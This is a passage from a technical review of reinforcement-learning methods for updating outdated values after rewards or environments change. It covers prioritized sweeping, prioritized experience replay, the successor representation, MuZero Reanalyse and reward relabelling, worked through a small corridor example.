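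On a harder task, steering a rod through obstacles, prioritized sweeping needed 14,000 steps with 100 updates per step, while optimistic Dyna needed 55,000. With 2,000 updates per step, Dyna improved to 21,000 steps but took almost twice as long in real time. Prioritized sweeping improved only to 13,500, which suggests that it had already learned nearly all it could from its data with 100 updates.

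### Where a sweep stops

A sweep can stop early when a change doesn't affect earlier states. In *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, Brea (2017) points out that a change in an action's value affects them only if that action is the best one in its state before or after the change. If the reward for leaving the corridor rose from 2 to 5, fetching the key would still be worth more, at 8.1, so the entrance would keep its value and no earlier state would need an update.

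The threshold can also stop a sweep too soon. With gamma at 0.9, a drop in value of 9 at the end of a long chain shrinks to less than 0.5 after 28 steps back, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves the means beyond that point at roughly their old values. An error that small seldom matters, but it can change the choice between two options of nearly equal value.

A model that updates slowly is a worse problem. If the agent's model averages one new reward of 1 with 1,000 old rewards of 10, its prediction falls by only 0.009, and a threshold of 0.01 then stops the sweep at the door. For environments that change, Brea suggests giving recent transitions more weight or, where outcomes are not random, replacing the old prediction. Both methods would also work for rewards. Replacing the prediction would lower it by the full 9 at the door, but in a noisy environment it would set off a sweep after every unlucky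 outcome.

### Smaller backups

Recomputing a state's value in full means adding up the possible outcomes of all its actions, even if only one of those outcomes has changed. van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, correct only the part that comes from the changed state:

$$Q(\bar s,\bar a) \leftarrow Q(\bar s,\bar a) + \gamma\, P(s \mid \bar s,\bar a)\,\Delta V(s)$$

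When the door's value falls by 9, the value of going to the door falls by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, from 9 to 0.9. The key room's value has then fallen by 8.1, so the value of fetching the key falls by 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, to 0.81. Passing on only the change saves computation when actions have many possible outcomes, but it saves little in the corridor, where each action has one.

A small backup takes about as much computation as calculating a priority, so the agent can correct every predecessor immediately instead of queueing each one for a full update. When a state reaches the front of the queue, the agent only has to take the highest of that state's corrected action values. A state's priority is the amount by which its action values have changed since the agent last took the highest, so small changes add up instead of being lost one by one.

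van Seijen and Sutton tested the method in a maze where a move could end on any of up to 15 squares. With one update cycle per step, it came close to the results of an agent that ran value iteration to completion after every step, at more than 400 times the computation. The two versions from 1993 did not come close with one cycle. Peng and Williams's did worst, because each of its backups covered a single outcome, usually with a probability of 1/15.

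### Features and neural networks

All of this requires the agent to recognize states it has seen before. The memory needed for the model can also grow with the square of the number of states, although Brea notes that it grows only linearly when each action has few outcomes.

For larger problems, Sutton and colleagues work backwards through features instead of states. In the matrix F of their linear Dyna, the entry in row i and column j shows how strongly feature j leads to feature i. When the weight of feature i changes, the agent queues the features with large entries in row i. On a 98-state chain, a version that queued the changed features and then updated all their predecessors learned the values best. That version also beat ordinary temporal-difference learning on Mountain Car, but a version that queued the predecessors one at a time never did.

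The efficiency comes from planning with one feature active at a time, which needs only a single column of F. Wan and colleagues found that planning from such artificial states made linear Dyna fail their adaptation test. Choosing the order of the features more carefully would not by itself fix this problem.

Finding predecessors is even harder with a neural network. The network usually predicts the next state from a state and action, and is hard to run backwards. An agent that sees camera images may never meet exactly the same state twice, so a list of predecessors would be nearly empty. Each update also changes shared weights and can shift the values of unrelated states, which makes the priorities in the queue unreliable. Brea suggests learning a map from raw input to a limited set of discrete states, on which sweeping could work as before. The map would have to preserve the differences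 that matter for reward, including any that start to matter only after a change.

### Prioritized experience replay

Deep reinforcement learning took up a simpler idea, which needs no model. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, started from DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning that stores its last million transitions and replays them at random. They made the agent replay surprising transitions more often. The surprise is the error δ, the difference between the update's target and the stored value. Transition i has the priority

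$$p_i = \lvert \delta_i \rvert + \epsilon$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps every transition in play. The probability of drawing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

When α is 0, all transitions are equally likely to be sampled, and a higher α favours those with large errors more strongly. A second version ranks transitions by error and uses the rank instead of the size of the error, so that a few extreme errors cannot dominate.

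Replaying some transitions more than others distorts averages. If an action's reward is random, the agent will replay the unusual outcomes too often and misjudge what the action is worth. Schaul and colleagues therefore scale each update by an importance weight,

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where N is the number of stored transitions. At a β of 1, the smaller updates fully offset the extra replays. In their main experiments with the first version, they set α to 0.6 and raised β from 0.4 to 1 during training. The median score over 57 Atari games rose from 111% to 128% of the human level, and learning took roughly half as long.

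Checking the error of every stored transition after each update would take too much computation, so the agent refreshes a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. New transitions enter at the highest priority. Older ones can keep a low priority long after a change elsewhere has made their values wrong.

Outcome devaluation in the corridor shows this weakness. Suppose the agent starts at the door, opens it once, and then returns to the entrance. The new record has an error of 9, so the agent soon replays it. Once the door's value has fallen to 1, the old records of going to the door have an error of 8.1, but their stored priorities are still near zero. If ten of a million records are of this kind, uniform replay would take 100,000 draws on average to reach one, which is 12,500 steps of play at DQN's usual rate. The low priorities make the wait longer, and the key's value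 still has to be corrected after that.

In an appendix, Schaul and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which raises the priority of the transition recorded just before a surprising one. It would not help here because the episode began at the door, so there was no earlier transition to prioritize. *Organizing Experience*, a comparison of replay with Dyna, identifies access to predecessors as a possible advantage of having a model.

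Replay also repeats each reward as the agent first recorded it. If the buffer holds 1,000 old openings and one new one, uniform replay with small steps leaves the door's value at the average of 9.99, as an averaging model would. Favoring surprises hardly helps. With α at 0.6, no importance weights and every priority up to date, the value settles at about 9.88. With full importance weights, it returns to 9.99. The weights remove a harmful bias when the environment is stable, but here they restore the influence of outdated records.

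As new records accumulate, prioritized replay can even delay the point at which the agent comes to prefer leaving. If no old records drop out, an agent using prioritized replay without importance weights needs about 13,700 new openings before it values leaving more highly, compared with about 5,100 under uniform replay. By then the old rewards of 10 have become the surprising ones, so the agent replays them more often.

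Finally, a replay agent detects a change only if a stored transition shows an error. If the designers lower the treasure's reward from 10 to 1 and the agent has not opened the door since, all its records still agree with its values, so no priority rises. The agent would need records of the new reward before it could start updating, whereas a sweeping agent could start as soon as someone corrected the reward in its model.

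### Gain and need

Both methods rank updates by the size of an error, but a large error need not affect any decision. If the treasure fell only from 10 to 9, a sweep would make the same three updates, and fetching the key, now worth 7.29, would still beat leaving. Mattar and Daw proposed a different rule in 2018, as part of a theory of how animals replay experience. *Exploring replay* explains its central idea, that an update matters if it changes what the agent does in the updated state. The benefit of an update at state x, for an agent now in state s, is the product of two quantities:

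$$\text{gain}(x) = \sum_a \left[\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\right] Q_{\text{new}}(x,a)$$

$$\text{need}(x) = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i\, P(s \rightarrow x \text{ in } i \text{ steps})$$

Gain is the extra value the agent would get at x by switching from its old policy π to the new one. Need is the number of times it can expect to visit x under its current policy, with later visits discounted. After a surprise, gain tends to be higher for the states behind the agent, where its choices may need to change, while before a decision, need is higher for the states just ahead.

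Under change A, correcting the value of fetching the key makes the agent leave instead, a gain of 2 − 0.81 = 1.19. If the agent is at the entrance, need is 1, so the benefit is also 1.19. But this update works only after the agent has corrected the values at the door and in the key room. In the corridor, each of those two states offers only one action, so correcting its value changes no choice and has zero gain. An agent that applied the rule to one update at a time would therefore calculate no benefit from starting. It has to evaluate the three updates as a group, or assign some value to updates that make later ones useful.

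If the entrance is 20 steps away and the agent is certain to go there, need is 0.12 and the benefit of the correction is 0.14. With only a 1% chance of going there, the benefit is 0.0014. A means the agent seldom uses, such as a fire exit, could still come first if the gain from a correct choice were large enough. This ordering is a sensible use of limited computation, provided the agent predicts its own future visits well.

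However, need depends on the agent's current policy. A state that the policy never reaches has zero need, however large the gain from updating it would be. In the second phase of the LoCA test, for example, an agent that estimated need from its recent episodes would assign zero need to every state outside the zone around T1, so its values there would stay out of date. One safeguard is the staleness bonus that Schaul and colleagues describe for replay, which raises a transition's priority the longer it goes without being replayed. This uses some computation on updates that currently look useless.

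Human replay may serve a similar purpose. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, which fits the rule. After feedback, when no choice was coming up, they replayed a path more if they had recently visited it less often. Prioritising by need would produce the opposite pattern, and Wimmer and colleagues interpret this replay as a way to preserve memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour. Even on that view, replay could help keep a rarely used means open to revaluation, because an agent that has forgotten where a path leads cannot work out the path's current value.

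## Recomputing values from an explicit model and reward function

Prioritized sweeping keeps the old values and corrects those that a change affects. A more thorough safeguard is to discard all stored values and recompute them from the model and the reward function, so that the value of a means depends only on its present consequences.

### Value iteration from scratch

The agent sets the value of every state to zero. It then sweeps through all the states and applies the same update to each:

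$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The first sweep accounts for rewards one step away, the second for rewards two steps away, and so on. Under change A, the door's value becomes 1 in the first sweep and the key room's becomes 0.9 in the second. In the third, the value of fetching the key becomes 0.81, and the agent leaves. The calculation does not use the old values of 10, 9 and 8.1. The same procedure works for change B if the model includes the open door. Two sweeps then give the direct walk a value of 9, even if the agent has never tried it.

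A chain that ends needs only as many sweeps as it has steps. In general, each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of gamma, because the update multiplies the next states' values by gamma, and neither averaging them nor taking the maximum can make the error larger. If the largest error at the start is E, the number of sweeps n that guarantees an error of at most ε is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(E/\varepsilon)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

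Cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes 66 sweeps at a gamma of 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 2,300 at 0.997. The formula holds for any starting values, so an agent that started from its old values would eventually reach the same answer. But if it stopped early, it could keep much of the old error, up to 90% after ten sweeps at a gamma of 0.99. An agent that started from zero and stopped early would also have errors, but they wouldn't come from the old means.

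The number of steps in a sweep grows with the square of the number of states, so a sweep with four actions and a million states takes about four trillion steps. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, a few million steps are enough. The number of states is the harder obstacle. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements, and an agent that sees camera images cannot list its states at all. Full recomputation is therefore practical only in small environments, and even there an error in the reward function produces errors in the values.

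### The successor representation

Much of the work in value iteration goes into finding out where actions lead, which doesn't depend on the rewards. The successor representation stores the result of that work. For each state s, it holds the number of times the agent can expect to visit every state s̃ under its policy π, with later visits discounted:

$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_{t+1} = \tilde s) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

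The symbol **1** counts 1 if the agent is in s̃ at that step and 0 otherwise. If R(s̃) is the reward for reaching s̃, the value of s is the sum of visits times rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\tilde s} M^{\pi}(s,\tilde s)\, R(\tilde s)$$

An agent that fetches the key reaches the treasure after two intermediate steps, so its discounted number of visits to the treasure is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The treasure is worth 10, so the value of the entrance is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. When change A lowers the treasure's value to 1, the agent needs only one multiplication to update the value of fetching the key to 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Because it stores visits for each action separately, it can compare this with the value of leaving, which is still 1 × 2 = 2, so it leaves at once.

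*Reward Bases*, which models how animals learn about several kinds of reward, also notes that recomputing values after any change in reward is trivial once the matrix M is stored. The drawback is the size of M, which needs a trillion entries for a million states.

Change B defeats the method. The stored visits date from when the door was locked, so walking straight to the door has zero expected visits to the treasure, and 0 × 10 is still 0. Seeing the open door from close by doesn't help either, because M holds only long-run totals and no record of single steps. The agent has to learn the new visits through temporal-difference updates, much as a Q-learning agent learns values. It could instead keep a table T of single transitions under its policy and rebuild the matrix as

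$$M = T(I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

With ordinary methods, however, the time for this grows with the cube of the number of states, which gives away the saving.

Even when only rewards change, the values can be wrong, because M describes where the old policy leads. For this reason, Carvalho and colleagues call the new values a good first guess. Suppose the corridor has a lobby, where the agent can take a coin worth 1 and stop, or walk on to the entrance. Under the old policy, walking on gives 0.729 discounted visits to the treasure and none to the exit. After change A, the agent therefore values walking on at 0.729 and takes the coin. But at the entrance it would now take the exit for a reward of 2, so walking on is worth 1.8.

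### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

If people use a successor representation, they should adapt better to changed rewards than to changed routes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* summarizes a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that tested this. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second picture onward, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Afterward, they said which of the two first pictures they preferred.

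Both swaps reverse which starting point is better. A Q-learner would not change its preference after either swap, a planner would change it after both, and an agent using a successor representation would change it only after swapped rewards. The 58 participants changed their preferences after both, but more after swapped rewards. They also took longer to answer after swapped pictures. The researchers proposed that people combine a successor representation with some planning, since the representation alone would have produced no change after swapped pictures.

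A planner that learns rewards faster than routes could produce the same gap. To rule this out, a second experiment placed a new reward in a state that the old policy seldom reached. A successor representation fails here even though only a reward has changed, because it multiplies the new reward by the expected number of visits under the old policy, which is close to zero. Participants did worse on this task than after an ordinary change of reward, which supported the successor representation.

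A larger online study by Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, did not reproduce that last result. Its 520 participants looked for rewards in a virtual apartment or bar with ten states. They learned the best path from the starting state, experienced a change in the later states only, and then chose from the starting state again. When the routes had changed, the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment switched paths no more often than in a control condition where switching was a mistake. They adapted well when the rewards had changed, even when a new reward was in a place they had rarely visited.

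An ordinary successor representation cannot explain this, but one that stores where random moves would lead can, because it gives every reachable place some expected visits. In the lobby, an agent with such a map would value walking on at about 1.26, which is below the true value but high enough for the agent to pass up the coin. This kind of map fitted the choices somewhat better than a planner that learns rewards faster than routes, but Musial and colleagues could not rule the planner out. People also responded faster after routes changed, the reverse of the 2017 finding. Both studies found that people adapt less well to changed routes than to changed rewards, but it is less clear how much they also plan.

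In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely less on the map and more on plain cached values. The researchers had expected high-risk drinkers to use a successor representation more, but found no sign of this.

### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

In large environments, an agent can predict features instead of visits to single states. Successor features are the discounted totals of the features it expects to meet, written ψ. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then

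$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

In the corridor, the features could be "reached the treasure" and "left by the exit", with weights of 10 and 2. Change A only lowers the first weight to 1.

Generalized policy improvement deals with part of the dependence on the old policy. The agent keeps successor features for several policies, scores every action under each of them with the new weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

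$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Suppose the agent in the lobby has stored one policy that fetches the key and another that leaves by the exit. Walking on is worth 0.729 under the first and 1.8 under the second. The agent uses the higher value and correctly walks on.

If the successor features are accurate and the new weights are a combination of those from training, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy, but it may not be the best possible policy. An agent whose stored policies all fetched the key would still take the coin. Changed routes also remain a problem because successor features, like visits, summarize how the environment worked before the change.

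The features also limit which goals the designers can specify. If the designers later want the agent to move quietly and no feature records noise, no choice of weights can express that. In most work, researchers have designed the features by hand. Methods that learn the features don't guarantee that the reward will be a weighted sum of them, so researchers usually add a penalty for the mismatch during training.

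Fixed weights also work poorly for some tasks, such as those where an agent should approach something at one time and avoid it at another. A method called the Option Keyboard uses a function to choose new weights in each state, but this function is another component that can go out of date.

### Planning at the moment of decision

An agent can instead search forward from its current state each time it has to act. With the 18 actions of an Atari controller, though, there are almost 1.9 million sequences of just five actions. Practical planners therefore look a limited number of steps ahead, H, and use a stored value for everything beyond:

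$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1} + \gamma^H V(s_H)$$

If the search stops before it reaches the changed reward, this last term reproduces the old value of the means exactly, however good the model is. Suppose the agent's model has the correct reward of 1 for the treasure, but its stored values are still 10 at the door and 9 in the key room. Looking one step ahead from the entrance, the agent values fetching the key at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Looking two steps ahead, it gets 0.81 × 10, which is also 8.1. Only a search of three steps reaches the treasure and returns 0.81.

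Looking further ahead reduces the weight of the stored value, but slowly when gamma is close to 1. At a gamma of 0.9, the weight falls below 1% after 44 steps. At 0.997, which MuZero uses for Atari games, it takes 1,533 steps.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which searches selectively. It encodes the agent's observations as a hidden state, from which its networks predict rewards, later hidden states, a policy and a value. Each simulation follows promising actions down a tree, adds one new state, and passes that state's predicted value back up. MuZero estimates an action's value by averaging over all the simulations that went through it.

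Averaging prolongs the effect of an old value. If every simulation in the corridor followed the key route, the first would end in the key room and the second at the door, and each would return 8.1. Later simulations would reach the treasure and return 0.81. The average would not fall below 2 until the thirteenth simulation. MuZero also uses its stored policy to decide which actions to simulate, and it tends to choose the actions it has simulated most, so an old policy can affect the decision in two ways.

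Schrittwieser and colleagues ran MuZero with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari. In Go, the trained system kept improving as its search time increased from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. In Atari, improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the system already played well with one, which amounts to following the stored policy. Playing well with so little search is an advantage while a game stays the same, but after a change, a system whose skill lies mostly in its stored networks has more to unlearn. This may be part of why MuZero fell short on the LoCA test.

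MuZero's model is also less explicit than a table of transitions and rewards. Its hidden states have to yield accurate rewards, policies and values, but they don't have to resemble the environment. Nobody can directly change the treasure's reward from 10 to 1 in the model, so the networks have to learn the new reward from experience.

### Rerunning the search on stored states

Search at decision time improves one action but does not change the stored networks. MuZero Reanalyse, a variant from the same 2019 paper, also uses search to correct the networks. It returns to states in the replay buffer, searches again from each with the current networks, and trains the policy on the result. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) contrast this with ordinary replay, which trains repeatedly on the same stored target.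 Reanalyse computes a new target each time, without the agent taking any action.

In the 2019 version, 80% of updates used a fresh policy target. The system also drew an average of 2.0 training samples from each state, compared with 0.1 in ordinary MuZero. To avoid overfitting the value function to this reused data, the researchers cut the weight of the value target to a quarter. The target for the value was

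$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{4} u_{t+5} + \gamma^5 v^-_{t+5}$$

where each u is a reward from the old episode and v⁻ comes from a recent copy of the value network. Some parts of the training targets are therefore much fresher than others.

| Part of the target | Where it comes from | How old information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, in 80% of updates | New search with current networks | Stored values and policy used in the search |
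| Policy, in the other 20% | Search from when the agent acted | The whole target is old |
| Next five rewards | Record of the old episode | Rewards and actions may be out of date |
| Value after five steps | Recent copy of the value network | Errors the network still contains |

The fresh policy target depends on the state and not on what the agent did there, so an old episode cannot bias it directly. The value target does follow the old episode, which can bias it, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found in 2021 that the benefit of using real recorded rewards seemed to outweigh this bias.

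However, their games did not change. An old trip through the corridor takes three steps, so its five-step value target includes the recorded treasure and stays at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 however often the agent reanalyses it. The agent also learns to predict rewards from these records. Reanalyse can spread a correction that the networks have already learned, but it cannot remove the old reward from the buffer.

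When the task stays the same, the method learns far more from old data. After 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyse reached a median of 731% of the human score across 57 Atari games, compared with 431% for the best earlier method without a model. The 2021 version could also learn from a fixed set of recordings without playing. In 44 of 46 Atari games, it matched or beat the agent that had made the recordings. So searching again can correct many poor decisions in old data, as long as the recorded rewards still apply.

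### The cost of fresh targets

For Atari, ordinary MuZero stored 125,000 sequences of 200 steps, or 25 million states. Running one 50-simulation search from each state would take up to 1.25 billion model evaluations, and the results would start to become outdated as soon as training resumed. Later work has tried to reduce the computation each search needs or to search less often.

*ReZero* (Xuan, Niu et al., 2024) searches the states of a stored episode in reverse order. The result for a later state becomes the value of the action that led there, so the search from the earlier state can skip that branch. It also recomputes the search results for the whole buffer at intervals, instead of searching again for every training batch, and collects new data with the policy network alone. On most of 26 Atari games, training took between a quarter and half as long, with similar or better scores. On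 Pong, it took 1 hour instead of 4.

The reverse order would also help with revaluation. If the model already predicts a reward of 1 for the treasure, a single backward pass over an old trip carries the correction to the entrance, even if each search is shallow. The interval between refreshes hinders revaluation, because the policy keeps training on outdated targets until the next refresh. Xuan and colleagues found a refresh rate that saved time without an obvious loss on Ms. Pac-Man, but the game's rewards stayed the same.

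*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) refreshes far less of its stored data. It applies to continuous control tasks such as controlling simulated robots, where the agent plans a short sequence of actions, takes the first and plans again. Once every ten updates, the method plans again from 20 stored states and puts the new targets back in the buffer. This reanalyses 0.8% of the training data, compared with a typical 99%, and adds only 10–20% to training time. But in a buffer of a million states, it would take an average of 500,000 updates to return to any one of them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes such a buffer as roughly a data set of expert decisions. After the task changed, many of those decisions would still be suited to the old task.

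The same method computes its value targets from the latest model and policy instead of from recorded rewards. In the corridor, this would remove the old 10 from the value target as soon as the model had learned the new reward. The targets still end in a stored value.

Faster search could let an agent look further ahead before relying on that stored value. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to expand many branches of the tree at once. It trained about 11 times faster than MuZero on a simulated lunar landing and 2.5 times faster on a small grid world, with similar results. An agent could use the time saved for deeper searches or more frequent refreshes.

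Fresh targets can also be wrong, because a new search may favour actions on which the model has had little training. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) adds a penalty for uncertain estimates when it reanalyses stored states. The penalty makes errors less likely, but it also favours familiar means. Suppose that, under change B, the model correctly values the direct walk at 9 but applies an uncertainty penalty of 1. The walk then scores 8, so the agent keeps fetching the key, which scores 8.1.

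## Relabelling stored experience with an updated reward function

When the reward function changes, the rewards stored in a replay buffer become outdated, and MuZero Reanalyse doesn't update them even though it runs fresh searches. Off-policy training, which learns from data that other policies collected (including the agent's own earlier ones), continues to use these old rewards. Relabelling replaces them with rewards computed by the current reward function. If the corridor agent's buffer holds 1,000 old openings of the door and one new one, relabelling gives all 1,001 a reward of 1, so the agent no longer needs thousands of new openings to outweigh the old ones.

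Relabelling requires a reward function that can score stored transitions. The function can be a formula written by the designers or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict reward, usually from human judgements. If the reward comes only from the environment, the agent first has to learn a reward model from experience. Relabelling won't change the stored reward if the model still predicts the old value of 10 for the treasure.

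### PEBBLE

Reward models make the problem pressing because researchers often update them many times while the agent trains. Early work on deep learning from human preferences avoided it with on-policy algorithms, which train on fresh data from the current policy and then discard it, but these need a great deal of experience. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the old experience and relabelled it. Their method has five steps:

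1. Before it receives any feedback, the agent explores for a bonus that grows with a state's distance from its neighbours in the buffer.
2. A teacher watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the judgements collected so far.
4. The reward model scores every transition in the buffer, and the new scores replace the old rewards.
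5. The actor and critic train on the relabelled buffer while the agent collects more experience, until the next round of judgements returns the process to step 2.

In step 3, the model turns predicted rewards into a probability that the teacher prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ⁰:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}$$

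If one clip's predicted rewards add up to 2 more than the other's, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the teacher's choices.

With 1,400 judgements from a scripted teacher, the agent did as well on three simulated walking and running tasks as the same actor-critic algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy agent given up to 2,100 judgements did worse than the same on-policy algorithm trained on the true reward. The two agents differ in several ways, so a test on a four-legged robot is more informative. In that test, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Across ten runs, relabelling alone greatly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

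Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when some labels never change. They filled the buffer with 50,000 transitions from random behaviour and gave each a reward of zero, which was close to the truth because random behaviour achieves little. Later versions of the reward model normally overwrite these zeros. When the researchers kept them fixed on a simulated walking task, the agent performed worse, even though these transitions made up only about a tenth of its experience by the end of training.

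Relabelling is still common. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model supplies the preferences. The agent collects its first data under an arbitrary stand-in reward, and the method relabels the whole buffer each time it updates the reward model. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a fixed data set, so it trains the reward model once, labels every transition and then trains the policy.

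### Change A in the buffer

Under change A, relabelling lowers the stored reward for opening the door from 10 to 1. This immediately corrects the training target for that action, but not the stored values. With a step size of 1, replaying the action once corrects the door's value. The agent then needs two more bootstrapped updates, one for going to the door and one for fetching the key, before leaving becomes the better choice.

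The agent can make all three updates without taking a step. If the buffer holds equal numbers of the corridor's four kinds of transition, random replay takes 12 draws on average, as in Dyna with a correct model. At a step size of 0.1, the agent makes 45 passes through the stored records instead of the 45 trips that ordinary Q-learning requires.

Deep agents usually have another delay, because they bootstrap from an older copy of the value network to keep training stable. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, refreshed this copy every 8,000 steps. With one-step targets, a correction in the corridor would need two refreshes, one to carry the door's new value to the key room and another to carry the key room's value to the entrance.

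Their agent also used three-step targets, which add up three stored rewards before bootstrapping. From the entrance, this target directly includes the treasure's relabelled reward, giving 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Relabelling would correct MuZero Reanalyse's five-step targets in the same way. But longer targets follow the old policy's actions, so they can undervalue a state where the agent would now choose better actions.

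### What relabelling costs

Relabelling a whole buffer takes one reward-model evaluation per stored transition each time the reward model changes. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) call this heavy computation the main limitation of PEBBLE's approach. Ibarz and colleagues avoided relabelling the whole buffer by storing transitions without rewards and computing the reward whenever a transition came up in a training batch.

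Labelling transitions when they are sampled takes less computation than relabelling the whole buffer only if the agent draws fewer transitions between reward-model updates than the buffer holds. The table compares the two methods for a buffer of a million transitions. The first column uses PEBBLE's settings for its walking tasks, with one training batch per step, as in Muslimani and Taylor's experiments.

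| | PEBBLE's settings | Ibarz and colleagues' settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between reward-model updates | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Training batches in that time | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Transitions per batch | 1,024 | 32 |
| Labels if the agent relabels the whole buffer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Labels if it labels each batch | 20,480,000 | 800,000 |

Labelling each batch takes a fifth less work than full relabelling in the Atari experiments, but would take about 20 times as much with PEBBLE's settings. PEBBLE averages three reward networks, so one full relabelling takes three million evaluations. That is still little computation compared with training the actor and critic on more than 20 million samples over the same period. Relabelling would take a larger share of the computation with a very large reward model or one that changes every few steps.

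An agent could combine the two methods by marking each stored reward with the version of the reward model that produced it, and recomputing a reward only when it draws an outdated one. It would then evaluate no more transitions than either method alone. With the Atari settings and uniform sampling, it would need about 551,000 evaluations, because many of the 800,000 draws repeat a transition.

Neither form of labelling updates replay priorities by itself, so under prioritized replay a relabelled opening can keep the low priority it had before the change.

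### One transition, many ends

A stored transition records what an agent did and what followed, so its reward can be recomputed for a different goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave their agent its goal as an extra input. After each episode, they stored every transition with the original goal and again with other goals, such as the state the agent had actually reached, and recomputed the reward for each. One test asked the agent to turn a row of bits into a target pattern by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 until it succeeded. Ordinary DQN solved rows of only up to 13 bits, because it hardly ever succeeded on longer ones during training. With hindsight relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 bits.

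In the corridor, such an agent would have one value for fetching the key when the goal is to reach the treasure and another when the goal is to leave, for which the key is useless. If the designers changed the goal from the treasure to the exit, the agent would use the second value and would not need to unlearn the first. Hindsight relabelling also records means as ends, since a trip to the key room counts as a success at reaching the key room. Because the agent takes the goal as an input, it keeps that success separate from the value of the treasure.

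Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, extended the idea to arbitrary reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour which reward an agent was pursuing. They used it to choose a task ψ for each recorded trip τ:

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\Big)$$

Here p(ψ) is the task's prior probability, and Z(ψ) corrects for how much reward the task offers in general. Without this correction, the formula would assign almost every trip to the task with the largest rewards. In the corridor, leaving at once earns 2 whether the treasure is worth 10 or 1, so the reward alone does not distinguish the two cases. But leaving is the best choice only if the treasure is worth 1. If both cases are equally likely beforehand and rewards are not discounted, the formula assigns the trip to the case where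 the treasure is worth 1 with a probability above 99.9%.

Hindsight relabelling serves a different purpose from relabelling after a change of reward. After a change of reward, the designers choose the end and apply it to every record, whereas in hindsight relabelling the end is chosen to suit the record.

### Relabelled preferences can narrow

Choosing ends to suit past behaviour can leave an agent unprepared for other ends. This can happen to an agent that balances several objectives, such as speed and saving energy. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective and a set of weights, called its preference, that determines how much each one counts. Because the buffer stores the separate rewards, the agent can recompute the total reward for any weights.

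Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added copies of stored transitions with new preference weights, some close to the original weights and others matching what the agent had achieved. The range of good trade-offs widened in five of six simulated robot tasks, and average performance across preferences rose in four. On a humanoid robot, that average rose from 323 to 1,613.

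A larger test gave much worse results. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the requested weights with the trade-off the agent had achieved. If a hopping robot soon falls over, for example, it then trains as if someone had requested the balance of speed and energy it achieved before falling. Relabelling harmed performance in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, improved it in one and had no clear effect in 16. In those 19, agents fell below 90% of the performance of an agent trained without relabelling on an average of 69% of the preference range.

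The usual conversion from achieved rewards to weights sets negative totals to zero, so an objective that only brings costs, such as energy use, can never receive any weight. Bonin and colleagues had already corrected this. The correction removed the harm on one task with a four-legged robot, but not on the hopping task.

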